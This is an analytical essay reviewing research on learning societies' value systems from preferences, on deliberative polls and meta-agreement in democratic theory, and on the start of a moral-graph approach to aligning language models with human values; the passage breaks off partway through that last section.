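Groups' value priorities are hard to combine when each group means something different by its values. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a society nearly agrees on what each value means. They learn this common meaning from people's comparisons of options, then learn how much weight different people give to each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* applies this method to choices between train routes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends it to sequences of actions, such as a firefighter's. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates the weights for one person at a time.

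### Common scores and separate weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat an interpretation of a value as an ordering of options, such as ranking train routes from least to most comfortable. To calculate with the ordering, they give each option *e* a score *A*ᵥ(*e*) that increases with how well *e* serves value *v*.

Everyone shares these scores, while the weights, which are positive and add up to 1, differ between groups. A person in group *g* ranks options by the weighted sum

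*S*_g(*e*) = Σᵥ *w*_g,ᵥ · *A*ᵥ(*e*)

A society's value system therefore consists of the common scores, a set of weights for each group, and a list of who belongs to which group. In the Dutch consultation, by contrast, groups could differ in their scores as well as their weights.

The method needs two kinds of data from each person: comparisons under a single value, such as which of two routes is more comfortable, and overall choices, such as which route the person would take. Three measures then describe how good a solution is:

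- **Coherence** is the share of a person's comparisons under a value that the common scores get right, averaged over people and values.
- **Representativeness** is the share of a person's overall choices that their group's weighted sum gets right, averaged over people.
- **Conciseness** is the share of choices on which two groups would differ, calculated for the two most similar groups.

Adding groups tends to raise representativeness, and giving each person their own group would raise it furthest. But it also tends to lower conciseness, because some groups end up nearly alike. To balance the two, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues maximise the ratio

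conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Suppose a solution with two groups predicts 80% of choices (its representativeness) and the groups differ on 50% of them (its conciseness). The ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If a third group raised representativeness to 85% but lowered conciseness to 30%, the ratio would fall to 0.3 / 0.15 = 2, so two groups would be better. The ratio only matters when choosing between solutions whose common scores are as coherent as possible.

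### The learning procedure

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with neural networks that calculate an option's score under each value from features such as price, and with random weights for each group. The researchers set the maximum number of groups.
2. It puts each person in the group whose weights best predict their choices.
3. It adjusts the networks and the weights slightly, to predict people's comparisons and choices better and to move the most similar groups apart.
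4. If the scores for some value fit people's comparisons less well than the best scores found so far, it raises the penalty for errors on that value.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. It also keeps several solutions in memory and occasionally changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The algorithm turns scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring *e* to *e*′ is exp *S*(*e*) / (exp *S*(*e*) + exp *S*(*e*′)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

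Learning the interpretations first and the weights afterwards can fail, because comparisons under a value show only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example where the gaps matter. Someone ranks three options 1, 3, 2 under one value, 2, 3, 1 under another, and 1, 2, 3 overall. If the options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on the two values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right overall order. Changing the third option's scores to (0.3, 0.7) keeps the order under each value, but then no weights produce the right overall order. Option 1 beats option 2 only if the first weight is larger, and in that case option 3 beats option 2 as well.

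People's choices therefore help determine the scores. This improves the predictions, but it also makes the learned meaning of a value depend partly on what people chose, not only on what they think the value favours.

### Swiss train passengers

The main test with real people used data from 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose nine times between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

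The data didn't include passengers' views on which routes were more comfortable, so the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts, they didn't specify which was more comfortable. Coherence was a perfect 1 in every run, but this shows only that the networks learned the researchers' definitions, not that the passengers agreed about comfort.

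With everyone in a single group, the learned value system predicted 80.7% of choices and gave almost all the weight to comfort. The researchers suspect that the algorithm used the open cases to give a higher comfort score to whichever route people tended to choose. If so, comfort ranked first partly because it had come to mean whatever passengers preferred.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of groups from 2 to 12, and the algorithm always used the maximum. The ratio was best with two groups, but these predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single group did. The researchers therefore used their own judgement instead of the formula and chose three groups, which predicted 84.5%.

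| Group | People | Largest weights | Choices predicted | Purpose of trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% business (9% overall) |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% business |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% | 16% shopping (8% overall) |

The time group contained many business travellers and the cost group many shoppers, which is a good sign because the algorithm had no information about why people were travelling. People in the cost group also had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car.

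Less encouragingly, a simpler network that ignored values and treated all the passengers as one person predicted 96.4% of their choices. Some of this improvement may come from the network memorising the 3,492 choices. If most of it is real, the passengers have more in common than the three groups suggest, and a weighted sum of three simple values fails to capture what they share. However, the network's scores matched the comparisons under each value only about half the time or less, so it could predict choices but not explain them in terms of time, cost and comfort.

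Two further tests show how much the definitions matter. When the researchers learned the scores first and the weights afterwards, a single group predicted only 75.0% of choices. When they left out the rising penalty in step 4, it predicted 89.5%, but the scores for time efficiency then matched only 64.2% of the comparisons. The algorithm predicted passengers' choices better when it could treat "time efficiency" as something other than a short journey.

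### Simulated firefighters and drivers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* uses simulated people to test a new version of the algorithm that also learns how to act on each group's values. Fifteen firefighters had five sets of weights among them for professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. Twenty-eight drivers had 14 sets of weights among them for reaching their destination, safety and comfort. Each simulated person compared 200 pairs of action sequences under each value and 200 by overall preference, and the researchers kept half of these comparisons for testing.

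They compared the new algorithm with the earlier one and with PbMORL, an existing method that learns several objectives at once but doesn't form groups by itself. The table shows how many of the test comparisons each method predicted correctly:

| Method | Firefighters: overall choices | Firefighters: single values | Drivers: overall choices | Drivers: single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm | 91.5% | 86% | 77.1% | 63–78% |
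| PbMORL | 92.2% | 86–92% | 89.0% | 65–88% |
| New algorithm | 96.8% | 95–97% | 90.8% | 75–89% |

The researchers also measured the range of good trade-offs between the values that each method's groups could achieve through their actions. For the firefighters, the new algorithm covered 96% of the range possible with the true scores, and PbMORL covered 77%. For the drivers, PbMORL covered slightly more than the new algorithm, 97% compared with 95%.

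The new version balances fit against differences between groups by minimising (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which puts more emphasis on fitting individuals than the earlier ratio did. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. It usually found four groups of firefighters, one fewer than the true number, and four to six groups of drivers instead of 14. The researchers think this is partly because different weights can lead to nearly the same preferences.

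The researchers generated everyone's comparisons from the same scores, so these simulations show how well the algorithm can find a common interpretation when there is one, but they don't test the assumption that people agree on what values mean. The learned scores for the drivers' comfort still matched only 74.8% of the comparisons. In a study of real people, such a low figure might look like disagreement about comfort, but here it came entirely from the algorithm's errors.

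### Weights depend on units

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that weights "must be interpreted with care", because they depend on the units of the scores. In its example, a driver chooses between a city-centre route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. Efficiency is twice as important to this driver, so the overall score is 2*x* + *y*, where *x* is efficiency and *y* is sustainability:

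- City centre: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

The driver takes the highway, although it is worse on the value that supposedly matters more.

Suppose the efficiency scores are travel times in hours. In quarter-hours they would be −7.2 and −8.4, and 2*x* + *y* would give −16.4 for the city centre and −18.0 for the highway, so the formula would now favour the city centre. To describe the same driver in quarter-hours, we need 0.5*x* + *y*. Efficiency would then seem half as important as sustainability instead of twice as important, although only the unit has changed.

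This makes it risky to conclude from a weight of 0.92 that most Swiss passengers care more about comfort than about time or money. The data recorded only which route was better under each value, not by how much, so they did not determine the units for measuring each value.

Comparing two people is safer, as long as the same scores apply to both. If a second driver's formula is *x* + *y* in hours, the first driver's weight on efficiency, relative to sustainability, is twice the second's. In quarter-hours the relative weights become 0.5 and 0.25, so the first is still twice the second. This is probably the best argument for the researchers' claim that value systems need a common interpretation to be comparable. If the two drivers' scores were in different units and we couldn't convert between them, we couldn't tell which driver cared relatively more about efficiency.

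Two people might rank every route identically for efficiency and still disagree about how much more efficient one route is than another, so people need a common scale as well as a common order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose learning the scale by asking experts to also state how much better one option is than another. They prove that with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned scores for the options compared differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking.

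### Two passengers who always choose the same train

Even when everyone shares the same scores, people's choices may not reveal how much weight they give each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, with known weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties. But for a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the learned weights were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a higher weight on sustainability can make up for a lower one on efficiency. In a firefighter simulation, where professionalism and proximity often conflict, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

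If people can also interpret values differently, we can learn even less from their choices. Suppose Lena and Oskar are train passengers. Let *s* be a route's speed and *c* its freedom from train changes, both from 0 to 1. Most passengers score time efficiency as *s* and comfort as *c*, and give the two values equal weight.

Lena means the same by comfort as everyone else, but has unusual weights of 0.8 for time efficiency and 0.2 for comfort. Oskar has the usual weights of 0.5 each, but to him comfort is mostly a matter of getting the journey over with, so he scores it as 0.6*s* + 0.4*c*. Their overall scores are

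- Lena: 0.8*s* + 0.2*c*
- Oskar: 0.5*s* + 0.5 × (0.6*s* + 0.4*c*) = 0.8*s* + 0.2*c*

| Route | Speed | Freedom from changes | Comfort, Lena | Comfort, Oskar | Overall, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow direct train | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| One change | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Fast, two changes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Lena and Oskar would make the same choice between any two routes, so no one could tell them apart by their choices alone. Asking each of them which route is more comfortable would reveal the difference immediately, because they rank these three routes in opposite orders of comfort. The researchers' method requires such comparisons, which makes it better than one that relies only on choices.

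But the method then uses Oskar's answers only to help fit scores for everybody. If nearly all the other passengers agree with Lena about comfort, the algorithm will score comfort her way and treat Oskar's answers as errors. It will also put him in a group with Lena's weights, because those weights predict his choices perfectly. A report on the passengers' values would then state that Oskar cares four times as much about time as about comfort, when he cares about them equally. His representativeness would be 100%, so that measure would not reveal the mistake.

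### Evidence that people nearly agree

Coherence should reveal disagreement about meaning, but it is an average. If one passenger in 100 understands comfort as Oskar does and the rest agree with Lena, the coherence of comfort on these three routes is 0.99. With 15 passengers like Oskar, it is 0.85, the threshold at which the newer algorithm accepts its first estimate and continues. A coherence of 0.85 could also mean that everybody shares Lena's idea of comfort but answers 15% of the questions carelessly. Reporting coherence separately for each person would distinguish a minority with its own interpretation from a population that makes occasional mistakes.

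When people disagree about a pair of options, the most coherent scores generally match the majority's preference. Scoring the two options equally doesn't help, because a tie counts as an error for everyone who prefers one of them. In a city split 51 to 49 over whether guns promote security, the method would therefore impose the majority's interpretation on everybody.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues support their assumption by citing sociologists such as Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, who described how societies pass on their values to new members. This is a reason to expect some agreement, but it doesn't show how much there is. They accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and suggest learning separate interpretations for different people in future work.

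Their practical example of agreement is medicine, where they mention values such as autonomy and beneficence. One of the works they cite for this is *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues. As its title indicates, the paper is about how to find out what the principles mean, which is different from showing that doctors agree about them.

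*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on doctors. The researchers had a language model draft clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts, rejected 60 and edited about half of the remaining 50. Eight physicians, two or three per case, labelled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or was neutral towards autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 59% of the time on average. Their agreement was 0.527 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

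This is well short of near-consensus, but most disagreements were mild. In 83% of them, one physician thought a value was neutral and the other did not. The physicians took opposite sides on only about 7% of the labels they had in common. When both thought a value was at stake, they usually agreed on which way it pointed, but they often disagreed about whether it was at stake. The cases were deliberately difficult, so doctors may agree more in routine work.

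Such disagreements can still distort the weights. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 physicians to choose a recommendation in every case, and estimated each physician's priorities using the same set of labels. Suppose the labels mark an involuntary psychiatric hold as a violation of autonomy, but one physician thinks that a patient in crisis has no autonomy to violate. Choosing the hold would lower her estimated weight for autonomy, even if she values it as highly as her colleagues do. The estimates are also imprecise, as only 11 of the 25 physicians had priorities that differed significantly from equal weights on all four values. If 50 choices are often too few to establish one person's weights under fixed labels, they are hardly enough to infer how that person interprets the values as well.

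## Deliberative polls: whether discussion can produce shared terms

People who mean different things by a value might come to mean the same thing by discussing it. Abia and colleagues suggest that in some cases, such as reconciling cultural differences in government, a group may need to work out a common value system through discussion instead of having software compute one.

Some advocates of deliberative democracy hope that public discussion will bring everyone to the same choice. In 2002 the philosopher Christian List argued that this hope is unrealistic and that democracy doesn't need such agreement. He distinguishes substantive agreement, about what to choose, from meta-agreement, about the terms in which to understand the choice.

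*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) illustrates the distinction with policies on religious schools. A government can ban them, allow private ones, or pay for them with public money. One person prefers the policies in that order, and an opponent ranks them in reverse. They disagree completely about what to do, but they are in meta-agreement if both see the choice as being about how available religious education should be.

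### Majority cycles and single-peaked rankings

List's interest in meta-agreement comes from an old problem with voting. Suppose three invented citizens each judge the school policies by a different value:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Most important value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilda | Ban | Private schools | Public funding | Keeping religion out of education |
| Hugo | Private schools | Public funding | Ban | Freedom from the state |
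| Nora | Public funding | Ban | Private schools | Treating rich and poor alike |

Nora puts private schools last because only some families could afford them, whereas a ban would at least affect everyone equally.

Tilda and Nora prefer a ban to private schools. Tilda and Hugo prefer private schools to public funding, and Hugo and Nora prefer public funding to a ban. The majority's preferences therefore form a loop, called a majority cycle or Condorcet's paradox. Whichever policy wins, two of the three citizens would rather have a different one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also decide the result. If the ban first faces private schools and the winner then faces public funding, public funding wins. If the first vote is instead between public funding and the ban, private schools win.

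Arrow's theorem extends this problem to many other voting rules, but it assumes that people may rank the options in any way. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur if everyone's rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

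When the policies are ordered from a ban to private schools to public funding, four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The other two, including Nora's, put the middle option, private schools, last. If Nora instead ranked public funding first, private schools second and a ban third, private schools would beat each of the other policies by two votes to one.

When an odd number of voters are ordered by where their favourites are on the line, the middle voter and everyone further left prefer the middle voter's favourite to any option to its right. Together they are a majority, so the middle voter's favourite wins that comparison. The same argument works for any option to its left.

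### From a common dimension to a ranking

List and the political scientist John Dryzek proposed that discussion can produce single-peaked rankings in three steps:

1. People settle on a common dimension for thinking about the problem, such as the availability of religious education.
2. They agree on where the options lie along it. A ban makes religious education least available, private schools make it more available, and public funding makes it most available.
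3. Each person picks a favourite point on the dimension and ranks the options by how close they are to it.

List and Dryzek regard the first step as a question about values, the second as a question of fact, and the third as a requirement of rationality. Someone who wants as much religious education as possible and accepts the first two steps would be irrational to rank a ban second.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) give another example in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. People discussing electricity sources may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will then rank wind first, gas second and coal third.

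People can share a vocabulary without reaching meta-agreement. Tilda, Hugo and Nora could agree on exactly how each school policy scores under each of their three values and differ only in how they weight them. They would then share a vocabulary, but their votes would still produce a cycle. To reach meta-agreement on the availability of religious education, Nora would have to stop judging the policies by how equally they treat rich and poor.

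### Nine polls and thirteen issues

List and colleagues tested the theory with deliberative polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, and invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the interview questions again.

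The data came from nine polls with 132 to 343 participants each, covering thirteen issues. Six polls were for electricity companies in Texas and asked participants to rank ways of meeting demand. Three of these also asked them to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other polls were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

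In a large group, somebody's ranking will nearly always fail to fit. List and colleagues therefore measured how close the group came to being single-peaked, using

*S* = *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose rankings are all single-peaked on one line. The researchers don't choose the line in advance but use whichever one fits the most people. For Tilda, Hugo and Nora, *S* is 2/3, because any two of their rankings fit a common line but all three don't.

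If nobody is indifferent between options, the minimum value of *S* is 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four, and 2/15 with five. To compare issues with different numbers of options, List and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, (*S* − minimum) / (1 − minimum), which runs from 0 to 1.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | *S*, before and after | Adjusted score, before and after |
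|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on electricity policies, one on tax sharing | 0.486, 0.627 | 0.23, 0.44 |
| Moderate | Three on electricity goals | 0.308, 0.424 | 0.14, 0.29 |
| High | Airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 0.751, 0.745 | 0.27, 0.25 |

*S* rose by an average of 0.101 across the thirteen issues. It rose most for tax sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. The four options for tax sharing have an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to a state requirement, and this order also fitted the most people.

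*S* rose more among participants who knew more at the end. List and colleagues had usable knowledge questions for ten of the issues, and for each issue they divided the participants into two groups by their final scores on those questions. *S* rose by an average of 0.147 in the better-informed group and 0.052 in the other. The groups started only 0.026 apart, so it is unlikely that the better-informed participants simply had more orderly rankings all along. On the three issues with high public attention, *S* rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest.

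The weekend itself seems to have caused most of the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. In each half, most or all of the rise in *S* for tax sharing came while that half was discussing it.

Participants did not simply converge on the same choice. List and colleagues measured agreement on first choices by squaring the share of people who chose each option and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This figure rose for only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In one Texas poll it fell from 0.54 to 0.28, while *S* rose from 0.37 to 0.50. List and colleagues write that the more people disagree, the more "they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

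They are less convincing on why *S* did not rise for the issues with high public attention. They say people had already discussed these issues in everyday life, so their rankings were already fairly close to single-peaked. But before the poll, the adjusted score was barely higher for these issues (0.27) than for those with low attention (0.23). For the British monarchy, *S* was at about its minimum both before and after the weekend, so years of public argument had apparently not given people a common way of ordering the options.

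A higher *S* makes cycles less likely, as List and colleagues confirmed with randomly generated rankings, but the polls give no example of discussion ending a cycle because none of them had a cycle beforehand. On every issue, one option beat all the others in majority votes both before and after the discussion, though the winning option changed in eight cases.

### Orderly rankings without shared terms

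A rise in *S* could mean that more people have come to understand a choice in the same terms, but it could also have other causes. With three options and no ties, a group's rankings are single-peaked whenever at least one option is ranked last by nobody, because that option can go in the middle of the line. People may have various reasons for not ranking an option last.

People who mean opposite things by a value can still have single-peaked rankings. Suppose Wade and Irene, who both put security first but disagree about guns, rank three policies: free sale of guns, licensing and a ban. Wade prefers them in that order and Irene in the reverse order, both for the sake of security. Their rankings fit the same line, so *S* is 1. They agree on which policy allows the most guns, but they don't share an interpretation of security.

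People with identical rankings also have an *S* of 1, whatever their reasons. The citizens who all wanted a bridge, some to end their old way of life and others to preserve it, would have an *S* of 1 if they also ranked a few alternatives in the same order.

List and colleagues note that participants may also take cues from politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit a left–right line, their followers' rankings will too, even if the followers have never thought about the line. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because *S* rose most among people who had learned the most. That is reasonable evidence that participants did more than copy. But the questions tested factual knowledge, and people can learn the same facts about power stations without coming to mean the same thing by "sustainable".

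The lines themselves give some evidence about whether people shared a dimension. Three of the Texas polls offered the same four options: renewable energy, conservation, new fossil-fuel plants, and buying electricity from elsewhere. List and colleagues think it plausible to order the electricity policies by whether their benefits are more environmental or more economic. But after the discussion, the line that fitted the most people was different in each of the three polls:

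| Poll | Best-fitting line after discussion |
|---|---|
| Entergy | Fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying elsewhere |
| HL&P | Fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying elsewhere |
| SPS | Renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying elsewhere |

The SPS line might be an environmental scale. The other two are hard to read that way, because renewables and conservation should be at one end of such a scale, not in the middle. They may be in the middle simply because they were popular. About 88% of participants in the Entergy poll and 80% in the HL&P poll ranked one of them first. A single-peaked ranking always puts an option from one end of the line last, so options that few people rank last tend to end up in the middle.

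The polls therefore show that discussion can make people's rankings more orderly, especially on questions they haven't thought much about. For tax sharing, it is also reasonable to infer that many people came to see the options as differing in how compulsory they were, because that is the obvious way to order them and 80% of the rankings fitted it. But the participants only ranked options, or goals identified by a short phrase. To find out whether they came to share an interpretation of a value, researchers would have to ask them before and after the discussion how well each option serves that value.

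### Simulated discussions and a laboratory experiment

Computer simulations can test whether rankings become more orderly when nobody exchanges reasons. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that simulated discussion tends to bring groups closer to single-plateaued rankings, which are like single-peaked ones but allow neighbouring options to tie as a person's favourite. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

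Sahrani (2025) explains and replicates the model in a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*. The simulated people take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, the others move to whichever ranking *r* makes this quantity smallest:

√( *b* · *d*(own, *r*)² + (1 − *b*) · *d*(announced, *r*)² )

Here *d* is the distance between two rankings, such as the number of pairs of options they order differently, and *b* is the person's bias towards their own opinion, from 0 to 1.

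Suppose the bias *b* is strong, at 0.8, and someone hears a ranking of three options that reverses their own, so all three pairs differ. If they don't move, the sum under the square root is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Changing one pair gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is smaller, so they move. But if the announced ranking differs from theirs on only two pairs, staying gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and changing one pair gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so they don't move.

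People with this bias therefore respond only to those with the exact opposite ranking, and discussion stops changing anything once no two people have opposite rankings. This is true of Tilda, Hugo and Nora. Any two of them disagree on only two pairs of policies, so none of them would ever change their ranking, and their majority cycle would last forever.

Sahrani's results fit this calculation. With 51 voters and three options, no cycles remained after discussion when the bias was below 0.73. When the bias was between about 0.73 and 0.85 and distance was measured by pairs, exactly three different rankings remained, and discussion could create a cycle in a group that had none.

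Sahrani points out that nobody in this model has any idea what the choice is about. People announce rankings, and others move towards them. If *S* can rise in such a model, a rise in a real poll doesn't have to come from shared terms. But real participants give reasons, so we can't use simulations to work out how often a real rise does come from shared terms.

Sahrani's own model adds beliefs about where election candidates stand on various policies. In discussion, people move towards a weighted average of one another's beliefs as well as of one another's opinions, and this produces fewer cycles and a higher *S*. This represents the second of the three steps, agreeing on where the options lie. It leaves out the first, because the modeller supplies the list of policies and nobody can propose a new way of looking at the election. When Sahrani tested the opinion part of the model against data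 from a large American deliberation, it predicted individuals' final views less accurately than the assumption that nobody had changed their mind.

A recent experiment raises the question of how long the effects of discussion last. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had 216 people divide ten points, worth €5 in total, between themselves and a refugee organisation. They decided alone, then in groups of three after an online chat of up to 15 minutes, and then alone again. On average they kept 6.3 points at first, 5.5 in groups and 6.1 when alone again. In groups made up only of people who had kept a lot at first, the averages were 9.0, 7.2 and 8.6.

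Under a rule that took the median vote and so didn't require agreement, 29 of 37 groups still voted unanimously. People seem to have gone along with their group and then largely returned to what they had wanted before. The experiment did not measure single-peakedness or shared terms, and a short chat about money is very different from a weekend with experts. Still, participants in the deliberative polls answered their second questionnaire at the end of the weekend, so their answers can't show whether a common way of seeing an issue survives once people go home.

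### Agreeing on a word

Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make rankings more single-peaked, but they deny that meta-agreement is a good explanation of how this happens or a good aim for a democracy.

They begin by noting that people in a discussion exchange words, while List describes meta-agreement in terms of how people conceptualise a problem. Members of a group may agree that fairness is the issue but have different concepts of it, as disputes over the meaning of moral words often show. To reach single-peaked rankings through meta-agreement, they must all apply the word to the same things. They must therefore agree on how the policies rank in fairness, and so also on what each policy will do.

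List and Dryzek treat this second step as a question of fact. Ottonelli and Porello reply that much political argument is about this step. People often share a goal but disagree deeply about which policy serves it. Wade and Irene would complete the first step immediately, by agreeing that security is what matters, but they could argue for years about which policy provides it.

If they did agree on which gun policies make people most secure, they would face a different problem, because "security" is a term of approval. Hardly anyone in a public debate argues for the least secure option. If security is the only standard, and everyone agrees on how the policies compare by that standard, everyone will rank them in the same order, from most to least secure, which is the full substantive agreement that meta-agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

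To leave room for disagreement, the model needs two approved values, such as productivity and fairness, and everyone has to see them as opposites. Ottonelli and Porello state the condition precisely. For any two options *x* and *y*,

*x* is more productive than *y* if and only if *y* is fairer than *x*.

Two values may order the options along different lines unless the options that do better on one value do worse on the other. Coal, gas and wind meet this condition in the example from List and colleagues, because each step towards cleaner electricity also makes it more expensive. But the Texas polls also included conservation. Using less electricity can be both cheap and clean, so it has no obvious place on a line between the two.

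Ottonelli and Porello allow a single description to take the place of the two required words if people evaluate it in opposite ways. A libertarian might support a policy because it is more laissez-faire, and a socialist might oppose it for the same reason. "Availability of religious education" can work like this too, since some people want more of it and others less. But people can share a way of describing policies without sharing an interpretation of any value, so a researcher can't tell from a common description alone whether two people who both rank freedom first mean the same thing by freedom.

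Ottonelli and Porello also object to calling people irrational at the third step. The economist Jonathan Aldred had given the example of someone who likes very short and very long hair but not medium-length hair. That person's ranking has two peaks on the dimension of hair length. Defenders of the theory can reply that the person must be judging hair by something else, such as how young or cool it looks. But they would then concede that a ranking may fail to fit because the person uses a different standard rather than because of faulty reasoning.

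Suppose Nora agrees in a discussion that the issue is the availability of religious education. She takes this to mean that it should be equally available to everyone, so she still ranks public funding first, a ban second and private schools last. According to the theory, she has accepted the first two steps and is now being irrational. Ottonelli and Porello think it more natural to conclude that she never agreed with the others about what "availability" meant. Often nobody can discover such a disagreement until people rank the options, so it is a mistake to assume that the earlier steps are settled by then.

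### Is meta-agreement easier than agreement?

Ottonelli and Porello reject defenders' claims that meta-agreement requires less of people than substantive agreement does and leaves more room for pluralism. Besides single-peaked rankings, meta-agreement requires everyone to adopt the same dimension, give the words the same meaning and accept the same facts. The first claim seems obvious because many more combinations of rankings are single-peaked than unanimous, but that comparison leaves out these other requirements.

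Substantive agreement, however, doesn't require people to agree about any of this. Ottonelli and Porello mention feminists who support abortion rights but might join people who oppose all abortion in backing a ban on certain practices, because the feminists consider those practices unsafe. Some feminists and liberals have likewise supported gender quotas in the name of equality, while making clear that they had very different ideas of an equal society.

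This comparison is fair if the aim is only to reach a stable decision. It is less fair if someone has to explain the decision on the group's behalf, because agreements like the one on abortion practices may rest on conflicting reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Ottonelli and Porello show that complete meta-agreement is very demanding, but List defines meta-agreement as a matter of degree, and a group may benefit from much less than complete meta-agreement. In New Haven, the rise in *S* from 0.515 to 0.803 would help prevent cycles even though a fifth of the participants still didn't fit the line.

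Their argument about pluralism is harder to answer. In a pluralist society, people want different policies and also see society differently, which they express partly by disagreeing about what words like "equality" mean. A feminist who stresses the differences between the sexes, a libertarian and a conservative can disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave is egalitarian or deeply inegalitarian. Meta-agreement would require all of them to use one meaning. It would also force their views onto a line between two opposed values, so that people who merely differed would become opponents, and anyone in the middle would seem to hold only a compromise, not a view of their own.

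Dryzek and the political scientist Simon Niemeyer had already said that a common dimension can be provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello answer that pluralism requires different views to exist side by side, and that replacing one shared view with another doesn't achieve this. Adopting a common dimension for a weekend seems a small sacrifice for a single decision, such as how to share property tax. The sacrifice would be much larger if a city wanted a permanent list of values to apply to every decision.

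The same objection applies to proposals to split a contested value into several labels. Ottonelli and Porello write that letting one group keep the word "equality" while the others find new words would seriously misrecognise what pluralism implies. A researcher can partly avoid this by using Chalmers's numbered labels in a questionnaire, since nobody has to give up the word in public debate. A city that publishes its residents' priorities can't avoid it so easily, because it takes a side if it prints "equality" next to one meaning and calls the other "equal opportunity".

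## The moral graph: values written out by the people who hold them

A city could ask residents to write out what they care about instead of deciding whose meaning of "equality" to use. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried something like this with 500 Americans. They wanted to describe people's values in a form developers could use to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot interviews each participant and, without using a fixed list of values, drafts a card describing one of theirs. Participants then judge whether some cards are wiser than others. The result is a network of cards called a moral graph.

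### What goes on a card

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a meal with a close friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

A card has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when they act on the value. Three people who value honesty may have three different cards. One attends to weaknesses in the evidence for a claim, another to ways a listener could misunderstand it, and another to whether the words feel true to who they are. In a talk, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord advises ignoring a card's title, because the list shows whether two people share a value.

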